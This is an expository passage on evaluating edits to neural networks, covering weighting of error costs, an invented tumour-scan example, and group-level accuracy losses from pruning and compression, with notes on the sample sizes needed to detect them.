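For edit B, this means that w must be below 60/50, or 1.2. If a new error counts 1.5 times as much as an old one, the edit removes 60 units of harm and adds 75. The break-even limit on the break rate is also divided by w. An edit that repairs 30% of errors in a network with 95% accuracy can break about 1.6% of the right samples if w is 1, but only 0.3% if w is 5. Edit A broke none of 800 right samples, but its true break rate could be as high as three in 800, so its ten corrections justify it only up to a w of about 3.

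How much an error matters can also depend on its kind. Suppose a network checks 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a tumour, and an edit to the network produces these invented results.

| | Missed tumours | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Corrected | 2 | 40 | 42 |
| Newly broken | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| After the edit | 26 | 50 | 76 |

Accuracy rises from 90.0% to 92.4%, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.003. The edited network misses six more tumours (26 instead of 20) but raises 30 fewer false alarms (50 instead of 80). If a missed tumour is as harmful as 20 false alarms, the total harm rises from 20 × 20 + 80 = 480 to 26 × 20 + 50 = 570. The edit is worthwhile only if a missed tumour is less than five times as harmful as a false alarm.

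The increase in cost is much less certain than the gain in accuracy, because it depends on only ten tumour scans whose results changed. Scoring each changed scan by its cost and calculating the interval as before gives a range from a decrease of about 35 units to an increase of about 215. The hospital would need to test the edit on more scans with tumours before accepting or rejecting it.

This calculation uses only the totals for each kind of error, so it gives the same result whichever patients' tumours the network missed. But it matters which samples are wrong when people have adapted to the old errors. Suppose doctors know which scans tend to mislead the original network, reread them, and catch half of the 20 missed tumours, leaving 10 unnoticed. A different edit corrects eight of the missed tumours but misses eight others, so the network still misses 20. Doctors catch six of the 12 remaining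 old errors, but they don't reread the scans with the eight new ones. The number of unnoticed tumours rises from 10 to 14, although the network is as accurate as before on scans with tumours and on scans without them.

### Losses in one class or group

Overall accuracy can rise while results get worse for one group. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed layers from a speech recognition system and retrained the part that connects the remaining layers to a language model. Removing two of 32 layers reduced the share of words the system got wrong from 21.6% to 21.1%. The share rose from 27.2% to 28.1% for Black speakers, who already had the highest error rate, and fell from 21.5% to 19.0% for Native American speakers.

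The rise for Black speakers has a p-value of 0.009, which just misses the Bonferroni threshold for seven groups (0.05/7, or about 0.007). The test also treated recordings as independent, though one person may have contributed many. The evidence is clearer with eight layers removed. The gap between Black and Asian speakers grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points, though overall error also rose sharply, to 37.6%.

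Hooker and colleagues found that the losses from pruning were concentrated in some image classes. Pruning half the weights lowered overall accuracy by 0.8 points, but the accuracy of 170 of the 1,000 classes changed significantly relative to the average. Chance alone would produce about 50 such classes at the 5% level, so many but not all of the 170 are real effects. Among the 170, the average loss was larger than the average gain. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, link such differences partly to how close each group's samples lie to the point where the prediction changes. Switching off units is likely to harm a group more if its samples lie close to that point.

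Opposite changes in different groups can also cancel out. Wu and colleagues counted how often language models preferred stereotyped answers. Compressing some models hardly changed the total, because the preference grew stronger for some demographic groups and weaker for others.

A breakdown by group needs many more samples than an overall figure. With 1,000 test samples and 11% churn, the standard error of the gain is about one point. For a group with 50 of those samples, it is √(0.11/50), or 4.7 points, so even a nine-point loss could be due to chance. Kolluri and colleagues analysed only groups with at least 200 recordings. An image test with 200 samples per group and the same churn could reliably detect only losses of about 6.6 points or more.

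The precision of a group's measured change in accuracy depends on the number of samples from that group, not on its share of the population. If an edit has no real effect on a group's accuracy, showing that it lowers accuracy by less than two points takes about 1,700 samples from that group at 11% churn. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, a random test set would need 34,000 samples to include that many. Collecting extra samples from small groups allows a smaller test set, and overall accuracy can then be calculated by weighting each group by its share of the population.

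Researchers should also choose the groups before seeing the results. If an edit has no true effect on any of 20 groups with 50 samples each, the worst-looking group will still show, on average, a loss of almost nine points.
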